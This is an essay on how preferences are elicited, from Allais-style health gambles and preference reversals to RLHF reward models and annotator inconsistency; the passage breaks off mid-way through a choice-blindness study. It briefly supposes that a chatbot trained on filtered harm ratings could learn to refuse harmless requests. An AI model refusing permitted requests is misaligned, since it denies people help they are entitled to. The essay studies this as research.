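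The choices below use probabilities from a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised for sums of money. A patient called Nadia chooses first between A and B and then, in a separate case, between C and D.

| Option | Full health | Chronic illness | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

A and B share an 89% chance of chronic illness. C and D are the same two options with that shared part changed to an 89% chance of death. Under independence, a shared part makes no difference, so someone who prefers A to B must prefer C to D. If full health has utility 1, death 0 and the illness u, then A has higher expected utility than B when u > 0.10 + 0.89u, which simplifies to 0.11u > 0.10. C has higher expected utility than D under the same condition.

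Suppose Nadia's utility for the illness is 0.85, and dread while waiting for the outcome lowers her utility by 0.05 whenever there is any risk of death. A is worth 0.85 and B is worth 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.8065, so she chooses A. C is worth 0.11 × 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.0435 and D is worth 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05, so she chooses D. She can avoid dread by choosing A, but C and D both carry a risk of death, so dread lowers their values equally and doesn't affect her choice between them.

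Hope can work in the same way. Going from no chance of a cure to a 1% chance may transform a patient's last months, while going from 50% to 51% may hardly affect her mood. Expected utility gives both changes the same value, because it requires a given change in risk to matter equally whatever the risk was before. Stefánsson (2020), in *Gambling with Death*, argues that this makes the theory too restrictive about life-and-death gambles.

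Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, extended expected utility theory to cover feelings people have before they learn an outcome, and showed that these feelings can make people's choices inconsistent over time. A month in advance, Nadia chooses A because she would spend that month in dread if she chose B. If the surgeon offers her B again on the morning of the operation, almost no time is left for dread. B is then worth nearly 0.8565, slightly more than A, so she switches to B.

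Real people make choices like Nadia's about health. Oliver (2003), in *A quantitative and qualitative test of the Allais paradox using health outcomes*, tested 38 participants and found that 17 violated independence, 14 of them in the direction Allais predicted. Random slips should have gone in both directions about equally often. However, the sample was small, and more than half of the participants did not clearly violate independence.

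Certainty seems to matter. In *Testing rank-dependent utility theory for health outcomes* (2003), Oliver compared expected utility with a theory in which people give probabilities unequal weight. When one option was certain, he found violations of expected utility that the other theory could explain, but when both options were risky, he found no evidence that it did better. This resembles the result in Murcia, where utilities were almost 0.2 lower when neither option was certain. Either dread or a tendency to misjudge probabilities would produce this pattern, and we can't tell from the choices alone which is responsible.

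The difference matters when health economists correct the results of standard gambles. If they adjust for probability weighting, they treat Nadia's choice as an error, even if she really would have spent a month in fear.

### Does the theory apply to a single operation?

Defenders of independence often appeal to a coin toss. Suppose Nadia will choose between two treatments if a coin lands heads, but will get a fixed outcome if it lands tails. The outcome on tails seems to give her no reason to choose differently on heads than she would without the coin toss. The argument is persuasive if she cares only about what happens after the coin lands, but it leaves out how she feels while waiting for it to land.

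According to Machina, the statistician Leonard Savage made the choices Allais predicted, but decided on reflection that he had made a mistake. But when researchers gave people written arguments for and against independence in three experiments, they found no clear overall shift in any of them towards the choices that fit expected utility. A preference that people keep after reading such arguments is arguably informed in Harsanyi's sense, though people can also reject a good argument.

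*Is Expected Utility Theory Normative for Medical Decision Making?* (Cohen, 1996) started a debate about this in the journal *Medical Decision Making*. Cohen argued that people must follow independence only if they already intend to choose the gamble with the highest expected utility, so it isn't a general rule of consistency. Justifying that intention would require showing that people who choose differently act against their own goals. Cohen doubted that this could be shown for many medical decisions, because an expectation describes the average over many repetitions, while a patient often decides only once and can't try again if the choice leads to death.

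Nease (1996), in *Do Violations of the Axioms of Expected Utility Theory Threaten Decision Analysis?*, replied that independence follows from more basic conditions that people may find easier to accept. He also argued that a theory of how people should decide doesn't fail just because people decide otherwise. He thought expected utility could be useful even if it isn't the final standard, as a kind of conversation between the patient and an imaginary decision maker who follows the theory. Esther might learn from it how much health she is giving up to avoid a very small risk, and then reconsider or keep her decision.

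Wakker and colleagues replied to the point about repetition that the four conditions concern a single choice, not a repeated one. They suspect that critics confuse the meaning of probability with the meaning of a decision. Someone may define the probability of heads by how often it comes up in many tosses and still bet on a coin only once.

Repetition makes expected utility less necessary. Wakker et al. recall a colleague of Samuelson's who refused a single bet with equal chances of winning $200 and losing $100, but was willing to take it several times. Over 100 such bets, the expected gain is $5,000 and the chance of an overall loss is less than one in a thousand. When there are many bets and only the total matters, maximizing the average amount of money works well. A person needs utilities mainly when she can't rely on the average, as in a single operation.

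This answers Cohen's objection about one-time decisions, but not his demand for a justification. Wakker and colleagues accept that the theorem alone doesn't justify expected utility, since a critic can use the same equivalence to reject both the theory and the conditions. They still think the conditions are easier to judge than the theory, because the conditions describe choices people can imagine. They also cite Peter Hammond, who derived independence from principles about sticking to a plan when nothing important has changed. Nadia could reply that something important does change during her month of waiting.

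Their other reply is that the conditions determine only the form of a person's utilities and leave the content to the person and to medical knowledge. This works for Miriam and Tom, who can value death as they like, but not for Esther, whose refusal conflicts with the form itself. Being free to choose any finite utility for death doesn't help her if no finite utility expresses what she thinks.

### Including hope and obedience in the outcomes

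A defender of expected utility can also describe the outcomes in more detail. Nadia's illness after a month of dread is a worse outcome than the same illness without the dread. If the outcomes of options A and B differ in this way, the options no longer share an 89% chance of the same outcome, and her choices don't violate independence.

A similar description could include a believer's wish to obey God. Suppose Esther gives full health a utility of 1, chronic pain 0.7 and death 0, but thinks it is wrong to gamble with her life and would lose 0.35 by doing so, whatever the result. Full health after a gamble then has a utility of only 0.65, less than the 0.7 for living in pain without one. She therefore refuses the treatment at every chance of success, although none of her utilities is infinite. Crossing the street isn't the kind of gamble she thinks is forbidden, so she doesn't lose the 0.35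 by doing it.

This method risks excusing any choice. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* examines how the philosopher John Broome dealt with the problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991). In Broome's example, Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences violate transitivity. But Maurice may say that staying home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering and respectable when it is Rome. If staying home therefore counts as a different outcome in each case, there is no violation.

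The stamp collector who paid 30 cents to get her own stamp back could similarly claim that stamp A after three exchanges isn't the same outcome as stamp A before them. If every such distinction is allowed, transitivity no longer rules out any preferences. Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Consistency alone then can't settle whether preferences are rational, because someone first has to judge which distinctions are reasonable. The paper on his argument disagrees, holding that decision theory assumes a description that already includes everything relevant to the person.

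In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg raise the related objection that if utility includes every impulse that can affect a choice, the claim that people maximize it becomes trivial. They also point out that representing someone as a maximizer of expected utility doesn't show that she is one, since a cash machine can be represented as a human bank clerk who never tires.

More detailed outcomes also create a technical difficulty. The theorem assumes that a person has preferences over every gamble among the outcomes. One of Esther's outcomes is now "chronic pain, having never gambled with my life", so it assumes she has preferences about gambles in which this outcome and death are both possible results. Such gambles are impossible, because by taking one she would have gambled with her life.

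Researchers can keep the method from becoming empty by testing it on new choices, because a value for obedience that has to change after every answer doesn't explain Esther's choices. If obedience is worth 0.35 to her, a treatment with a chance p of success is worth p × 0.65 + (1 − p) × (−0.35) = p − 0.35. She should then refuse every gamble to escape a state with a utility of 0.7, but accept a gamble to escape a state with a utility of 0.5 when the chance of success is above 85%. If she refuses even then, obedience must be worth more than 0.35 to her. If she refuses every gamble, and the worst living state she can imagine has a utility of 0.1, obedience must be worth at least 0.9.

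If one figure fits all her answers, expected utility can represent Esther. The standard gamble still gives chronic pain a score of 1, although the pain's utility to her is 0.7. To find the 0.7, an interviewer could ask her to compare two gambles that both involve a risk of death, as in the Murcia experiment. The 0.35 she loses by gambling with her life would then apply to both gambles and cancel out.

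## Does a preference exist before the question is asked?

Looking for Esther's utility of 0.7 assumes that she had a preference before the interviewer asked. Many psychologists think people often form a preference while answering, based on whatever the question draws their attention to. If so, two questions about the same thing can produce two different preferences, and neither has to be a faulty measurement of an underlying preference.

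### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known evidence comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, describe three experiments with pairs of bets like this one:

- Likely bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- Long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

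On average the likely bet pays $3.95 and the long shot $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They chose the likely bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they asked a higher price for the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they asked more for the likely bet only 6% of the time. Expected utility theory rules out such preference reversals, because the same utilities should determine both the choice and the price.

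Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the prize, which is already an amount of money, and adjusting downwards for the risks. The $4 prize needs little adjustment, but the $16 prize needs a lot, and people don't adjust it enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. One participant said his view of a bet changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something". A similar effect, scale compatibility, affects time trade-offs.

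When students named the most they would pay for a bet, reversals were less common but still occurred 51% of the times they had chosen the likely bet. In the last experiment, 14 students played for real money with a roulette wheel. They judged everything three times, and before the final round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. They reversed 56% of the times they had chosen the likely bet.

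Careless answers can't easily explain this. Suppose a student truly prefers the likely bet with probability p, and that choices and prices each misreport the true preference at some fixed rate. Let a be the share of cases in which choice and price both favour the likely bet, and d the share in which both favour the long shot. Let b be the share in which the student chooses the likely bet but prices the long shot higher, and c the share with the opposite reversal. If the errors are independent, then

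p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / (a + d − b − c).

The left side is at most 0.25, which it reaches when p is 0.5. In the first experiment a was 0.085, b 0.425, c 0.031 and d 0.459, so the right side is about 0.29. It also exceeds 0.25 in the other two experiments. The model comes closest to fitting at p = 0.5, but then both kinds of reversal should be equally common, and they were far from equally common.

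This calculation treats all students and all bets alike, so it isn't conclusive. The choices followed a clear pattern, which is evidence against the possibility that they were close to random and only the prices reflected a preference. In the second experiment, students chose the likely bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when the long shot carried the smaller one. The size of the losses had no such effect on prices.

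One student interviewed by Lichtenstein and Slovic had three times chosen a 35-in-36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of winning 1,600. His final prices were 400 points for the likely bet and 550 for the long shot. If he acted on all these answers, an experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the likely bet, buy that back for 400 and keep 150 points. Of the 11 students interviewed about their reversals, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about this kind of exchange, and two refused. Those who changed their answers may have recognised a mistake or just wanted the interview to end.

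### Answers with no opinion behind them

Some people answer a question without having a view on it. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews in which the same American voters answered the same policy questions up to three times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

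Suppose a share k of voters has a fixed opinion and the rest answer at random. The expected agreement between two interviews is k + (1 − k)/2, and setting this equal to 13/20 gives k = 0.3. On these assumptions, 70% of voters had no opinion on the question. A quarter of that group would give the same answer three times in a row by chance, and their answers would look the same as those of people with a fixed opinion.

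Converse found that this model fitted almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity. Across the policy questions, people's earliest answers also predicted their last answers about as well as their middle answers did. If opinions had been changing gradually, the middle answers should have predicted the last ones better.

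The same pattern would appear if everyone had a weak but stable leaning and sometimes answered against it. Asking each person the same question many times would help to distinguish this from random answering, because random answers would split about evenly and a leaning would favor one side. Poor wording is unlikely to be the full explanation, since people who had raised an issue unprompted gave much more stable answers to the standard question about it.

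Constructed preferences differ from random answers because they vary predictably with the question. Slovic argued in a 1995 article, *The construction of preference*, that this is why methods that ought to be equivalent give systematically different results. People still draw on preferences they already have when they construct an answer. The students presumably all preferred larger prizes, better odds and smaller losses, but many of them seem to have lacked a settled rate of exchange between these things and had to work one out when a question required it.

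According to Wakker and colleagues, this view treats eliciting preferences as constructing them rather than measuring them. They want researchers to work more interactively with patients to build preferences that represent the patients' interests, rather than accept inconsistent answers as they stand.

### Discovering a preference through practice

The economist Charles Plott proposed a rival view, the "discovered preference hypothesis", in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). On this view, people have consistent preferences but need practice and feedback to find out which choices satisfy them. Their choices in an unfamiliar task are therefore a poor guide to their preferences at first, but become a better one with experience. Consistent with this, new credit card holders pay far more in fees than experienced ones.

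Preference reversals have also become less common in some experiments where people trade bets repeatedly in a market. The students at the roulette wheel had repeated their answers too, but they had little feedback to learn from because they gave all their answers before playing the bets that counted.

Reversals can become less common even if people haven't discovered what they prefer. A trader who keeps losing money may adopt a rule that stops the losses, such as never paying more than the average payout, without learning which bet she likes. One test is to start several groups at different market prices. The groups should end up with similar valuations if people are discovering preferences they already had, but their valuations should still depend on the starting prices if the market is helping to construct those preferences.

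People are most likely to have a preference before they are asked when they make a decision often and soon feel its results, such as what to eat for lunch or which painkiller to take for a recurring headache. If the question is unfamiliar and requires a number, such as how many healthy years are as good as ten years in a wheelchair, they are more likely to form the preference while answering.

People get very little practice at making decisions about their own death. A patient who has had chemotherapy can draw on that experience if a doctor offers it again. But nobody can experience death before choosing, and people who answer a standard gamble in a questionnaire never receive its outcome. Still, a person can have a firm preference without practice. Esther refuses to gamble with her life because of a conviction she has held for years, not because of feedback. She may have a definite preference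 about gambles with death but none about whether ten years of pain are worth seven healthy years or eight.

### The same patients, judged again

People also get little feedback on their answers to moral questions about other people's lives. In *Moral Change or Noise*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features: child dependants, years of life to be gained, years on the waiting list, expected working hours, past drinking, past violent crimes, obesity and the chance of rejecting the kidney.

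Participants could complete up to five sessions, usually about two days apart, with 60 comparisons in each. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and patients each time so that people would not remember the repeated comparisons. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The analysis covers the 404 who completed at least three sessions, of whom 132 completed all five. The people who dropped out may have been less careful, in which case the results understate how much answers vary.

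Participants departed from their own more frequent answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. These rates are larger than they look, because even someone who answered ten times by tossing a coin would depart from their more frequent answer only about 38% of the time on average. That figure is below 50% because the benchmark is whichever answer came up more often.

Participants gave the least stable answers when they found a comparison difficult and when they weighed many features. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just random noise. But noise alone would make difficult comparisons less stable, because in a logit model the same amount of randomness changes more answers when the two options are close in value.

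The researchers found better evidence of real change by fitting a model to each participant's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, which noise alone would not produce, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). The 147 people above the median for stability in both their answers and their models came to rely more on whichever feature mattered most in their choices. The 153 below the median on both kept using many features and changing how much weight they gave each one.

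### How instability affects prediction

Keswani and colleagues then trained three kinds of model to predict the answers. Two were neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) trained separately for each participant. One of these scored each patient and chose the patient with the higher score. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The third was GPT-2, an early language model, trained on half of everyone's answers pooled together. Its error rate differed by only 5 points between those two groups, but it made more errors than the personal models in every group.

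The researchers also trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For the least stable group, errors increased with the number of questions since training in three of four tests. Regression estimates show an increase of at most about four percentage points, while the group's error rate started 6 to 16 points above the most stable group's. Most of the difficulty in predicting these people therefore seems to come from inconsistency that was present from the start, or from ways of deciding that the model couldn't capture, rather than from change over a few days. Larger changes may occur over months or years.

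### Reasons people give and features they use

At the end of the fifth session, participants scored and ranked the features by how much each had influenced their decisions, and could also describe their strategy in words. The researchers compared these reports with Shapley values, which measure how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions.

The scores matched the choices least well for the people who answered most consistently. They relied on few features but reported that more mattered, whereas less consistent participants both used and reported many. The difference between groups was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and neither the rankings nor the written strategies showed a clear difference. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat consistency as a sign of self-knowledge. A participant may sincerely believe that she considered a patient's drinking when it had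 almost no effect on her answers.

### Error, learning or a change of mind

Suppose a participant called Leo gives the kidney to a mother of three on Monday, and on Thursday gives it to a childless man who would gain more years of life.

Leo may have misread the second question or been tired. In that case he would probably go back to the mother if asked again, and his answers over several weeks would vary around the same average. Or he may have learned from dozens of comparisons that years of life matter most to him. His answers should then become more consistent, stay that way, and follow the same pattern for patients he hasn't seen before. Finally, he may have come to believe that having children shouldn't affect who gets treatment. In that case both answers were accurate when he gave them, the new view should last, and he may be able to say what changed it.

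Choices alone often can't separate these explanations. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the stable participants who came to rely on fewer features may have been working out what they cared about, or may have been saving effort. Timing can help distinguish the two, because fatigue should build up during a session and ease before the next one, while what participants learned should carry over.

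Researchers could also show Leo both answers and ask which he stands by, as Lichtenstein and Slovic did with their students. Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices, but their findings suggest this has limits, because someone who can't say which features drove his choices may also be wrong about why the choices changed.

The reason Leo's answers differ affects what a machine should learn from them. If Leo was tired, it should give Thursday's answer less weight. If he learned something or changed his mind, it should follow the later answer. If both answers contain random error, it should combine them. Developers face the same problem when the training data for language models contains inconsistent judgements. Choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their answer, makes the problem harder.

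### Is there a rational agent inside the person?

When a person's choices are inconsistent, many economists try to work out what the person would prefer if they made no errors. This is called preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, count Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker's correction of standard gamble utilities as an example.

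In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel published a more cautious method. It ranks one option above another only if irrelevant circumstances, such as how a shop displays the two, don't change which one the person chooses. An economist may first discard choices the person made when unable to pay attention or process the information properly. If the remaining choices conflict, the method gives no ranking. For a student who chooses the likely bet but prices the long shot higher, it wouldn't rank the two bets unless the economist had grounds for discarding one of the answers.

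When people value the same thing differently in different situations, there are often no grounds for deciding which value is right. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students who chose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had first received the mug as a gift wanted $7.12 to give it up. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it twice as much, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

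Their main argument concerns a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but also perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how good the fruit would be for him and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine which is better overall. If they don't, and he feels drawn to whatever is at the front, he makes no error in reasoning by taking it. Removing all of Joe's errors may therefore leave his choices as dependent on the display as before.

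If rationality required SuperReasoner to rank every pair of options, he could choose a ranking arbitrarily, but it would tell us nothing about what Joe already preferred. Infante and colleagues conclude that purification involves imagining an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychology explains the shell's errors, but they find no account of how the agent inside would form consistent preferences. They accept that some choices are clear mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity. Those options can be ranked objectively by price, but cake and fruit have no objective ranking.

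*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which is usually understood as a matter of whether her attitudes fit together. A purified preference could then be part of a coherent set of attitudes without having existed in her mind beforehand. This answers the objection about an inner agent, but there may be several ways to make the attitudes coherent. The student with the two bets could either choose the long shot or lower its price, and coherence gives no reason to prefer one change over the other.

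### What an answer can still track

Even if Infante and colleagues are right, many preferences stay the same under every reasonable way of asking. If Anna's three utilities for life in a wheelchair apply to each year, ten such years are worth 9, 7 or 5.6 healthy years. All three figures imply that she prefers nine and a half healthy years to ten in a wheelchair, and ten in a wheelchair to five healthy years. If she said otherwise, she would misreport her preferences. But the figures differ on whether she prefers eight healthy years to ten in a wheelchair, and she may have no preference there for her answer to report correctly or incorrectly.

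An answer can also track what a person will do in a particular setting. We can test whether Anna's reply to an interviewer predicts her reply to a surgeon without assuming that a hidden preference lies behind both. The Dutch flu vaccination studies show that such predictions can be accurate. But their accuracy depends on the setting, so a good forecast of what Anna will accept from one surgeon may fail if another surgeon describes the same risks differently.

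A more demanding standard is what Anna would stand by after seeing her conflicting answers and hearing what each implies. Different interviewers could start with different questions and see whether she reaches the same final answer. If she does, that is good evidence that the preference is hers rather than a product of the interview. If she doesn't, the order of the questions helped shape her preference. A health service that uses her final figure would then have to defend how it asked, because it couldn't claim to have measured a preference that already existed.

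## What does a machine learn from stated judgements?

Developers of language models ask people which of two replies is better and train the models on the answers. People base some answers on settled preferences and form others on the spot, but both kinds enter the training data in the same way.

### From judgements to behaviour

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Annotators, often paid online workers, read a prompt and two replies and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that gives each reply a score. They then adjust the language model so it produces high-scoring replies more often, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

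Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula that this last step approximates:

new probability of a reply = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z.

The number β sets how strongly the reward shifts the language model's replies, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model answers a worried patient bluntly 80% of the time and gently 20% of the time. If the gentle reply earns a reward 2 points higher, the share of gentle replies rises to 65% when β is 1 and to 93% when β is 2.

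Annotators see only a tiny fraction of the replies a language model could produce, so the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest. A reward model usually starts out as a language model, and that starting point also affects how it extrapolates. Christian and colleagues compared ten reward models built on two families of language models, Gemma and Llama. Two of them, one from each family, had been trained by the same developer on the same human preferences. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom". The researchers traced the difference to the original language models, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data. A reward model's scores therefore depend partly on the text its language model was trained on before annotators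 were involved.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two replies, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Health economists use this same logit formula in discrete choice experiments, and developers fit it to annotators' choices in the same way. If one reply leads another by 1 point, the probability that an annotator picks it is 73%, and a 3-point lead raises that to 95%. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 points to every reply's score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

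In the model, each reply has a fixed value, and an annotator's answer is a noisy reading of it. The noise can push an answer either way. The formula also gives the same lead, about 0.5, for a group in which everyone leans slightly towards A and for one in which 62% of people firmly prefer A and 38% firmly prefer B.

### Why more answers don't remove a bias

Suppose B is slightly better medical advice than A, so that the true difference r_A − r_B is −0.5. If annotators answer as the model assumes, 38% of them choose A. Now suppose annotators accidentally reverse a fifth of their answers, perhaps by clicking the wrong button. The share choosing A rises to 43%, which corresponds to a difference of −0.3. The reward model underestimates B's lead, but with enough answers it still ranks B first.

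A bias, by contrast, can reverse the preference the model learns. Suppose A is warmer in tone, and the instructions ask which reply is more "supportive". If this wording adds 1.0 to the apparent value of A, the model learns a difference of −0.5 + 1.0 = +0.5, and 62% of annotators appear to prefer the worse advice.

Collecting more answers makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error. The standard error of the estimated difference is 1 / √(n × P × (1 − P)), where n is the number of answers and P is the share choosing A. With 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, which excludes the true value of −0.5. With 10,000 answers, it runs from 0.46 to 0.54.

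Highly reliable judgements can still be biased. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to place advertisements in their replies, repeatedly split its human judgements into random halves and compared the results. The reliability was 0.975 when the advertisements were labelled and 0.966 when they weren't, where 1 means perfect agreement between the halves. The averages would be similar if the researchers repeated the study with similar people and the same questions. But any bias in the questions would affect both halves. The researchers guarded against one such bias by randomising the order of the two replies.

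### Refusing at any price

A single score also misrepresents people who refuse certain trade-offs. Suppose Esther, an annotator, won't accept any risk of death for better health. When she compares replies to patients, she always rejects any that recommends a dangerous operation, however large the benefit.

No finite difference in scores fits Esther's answers best, because the fit keeps improving as the scores move further apart. The size of the final gap therefore depends on when training stops, not on Esther's preferences. Suppose training stops when recommending the operation lowers a reply's score by 6 points. A reply that recommends it but is 7 points better in other respects will then score higher than one that doesn't, although Esther would still reject the first.

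Developers usually pool answers from many annotators. Suppose 20% of them are like Esther and never choose the reply recommending a particular operation, while the other 80% choose it nine times out of ten. That reply wins 72% of comparisons, which gives it a lead of 0.94. The lead would be 2.2 if the model were fitted only to the annotators willing to consider the operation, and no finite lead would fit the others. Pooling in the refusals reduces the lead but leaves it positive, so training makes the language model more likely to recommend the operation to everyone, including patients who share Esther's conviction.

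### Do annotators give the same answer twice?

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether annotators' answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They looked for inconsistent answers in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies during conversations. In the other, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. A language model wrote the requests to range from harmless to dangerous, and the selection deliberately favoured borderline cases.

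The researchers first searched for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent. For PRISM, the main table gives 136 of 683 pairs (20%), but an appendix gives 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) for the same level of similarity, so the true rate is unclear. Similar prompts also don't guarantee similar replies. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical replies. In the other cases, the annotator may have liked one reply better.

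In 44 cases, the same annotator gave the same chatbot's reply to the same prompt scores that differed by 15 to 90 points. One annotator gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the annotator had no preference to report, and 14 as constructed preferences. These labels depend partly on the researchers' view of which content people could have preferences about. The 44 cases were selected because the scores differed, so they don't show how common this instability is.

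### The effect of wording

PluriHarms also compared ratings of three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent. In 17% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version.

The averages show which of these differences would disappear in a large sample.

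| Pair of requests | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | People differing by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |
| Security research | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Goldman Sachs | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |

For the security requests, many people rated the two wordings very differently, but the differences almost cancelled out in the average. For the reactor requests, the average changed by 15 points, so a reward model would learn a different level of harm depending on which wording it was trained on, however many people rated it. Only one researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some annotators may have seen a real difference between them. Still, the two pairs show why the share of inconsistent people is a poor measure of bias.

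Other studies suggest that stability depends on the task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, with the texts in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the instructions changed agreement among human annotators by about 0.07, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. People may have to weigh competing values less when they rate similarity than when they judge whether a request is harmful.

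### What happens when inconsistent people are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked how much the less consistent annotators affect the overall judgements in PluriHarms. Nobody rated the same request twice, so they measured consistency indirectly. They sorted the requests into themes such as child harm and privacy, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation they would expect in a random selection of that person's ratings. Ratings count as consistent if the ratio is well below 1, while a ratio near 1 means the person's ratings varied as much within a theme as across unrelated requests.

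According to the paper, filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority judgement about whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests and moves mean ratings by 13.2 points. The detailed results suggest smaller effects. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average than those of the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about half that, 6.6 points.

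To study majority judgements, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each request and counted it as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the result for 17 of the 150 requests (11%), compared with drawing from everyone. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11 (7%). The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of 150, so the paper's figure may combine the two comparisons. The dataset has many borderline requests, which makes changes more likely than in a typical collection.

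### Consistency and truth

A careful annotator can look inconsistent by this ratio. Suppose Maya rates each request by how dangerous it is. Within the theme of child harm, she gives 5 to a parent's question about car seats and 95 to a request for help with abuse. Owen gives about 85 to every request that mentions harm to children and about 25 to every request about privacy. Owen's ratio is low because his ratings depend on the theme. Maya's ratio is near 1, although she might give the same ratings if asked again. If people like Maya were removed from the training data, the reward model's scores would depend more on the subject of a request than on its danger.

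The same problem could help explain why people with low ratios gave higher harm ratings. Someone who sees harm in most requests may rate everything in a dangerous theme close to 100, so their ratings within that theme can't vary much. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements. The correlation between the ratio and the mean rating is strong (−0.65), but it doesn't show that the stricter people are right. If the permissive half is right, a chatbot trained on the filtered ratings would learn to refuse harmless requests.

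Even repeating the same question would measure only whether people's answers are stable. In the study of text similarity, annotators were consistent with themselves but often disagreed with each other, so if there is a correct answer, many of them were consistently wrong. Their agreement about similarity in meaning was 0.33, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

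Filtering out inconsistent annotators can also remove people who have real but conflicting values. PluriHarms includes a request for the objects that academic studies most often document in cases of self-harm. An annotator may want researchers and worried parents to get an answer but fear that it will help someone hurt themselves. If her rating depends on which concern comes to mind first, each rating still reflects something she cares about. An annotator who never thinks about the parents will be more consistent, but her judgement won't necessarily be better.

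Li and colleagues treat disagreement as information about people's values, and found that models predict harm ratings better when adapted to the individual annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that some variation is informative, since someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning from. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio, so filtering probably wouldn't exclude a particular social group. It would still make the average judgement stricter.

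### Defending a choice one didn't make

People may fail to recognise their own judgements moments after making them. In the original choice blindness experiment, researchers secretly swapped photographs of faces after participants had chosen between them, and participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran a similar test with the kind of comparisons used in RLHF. Fifty annotators each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After four of these choices, Wu showed them the reply they had rejected on the next page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice.

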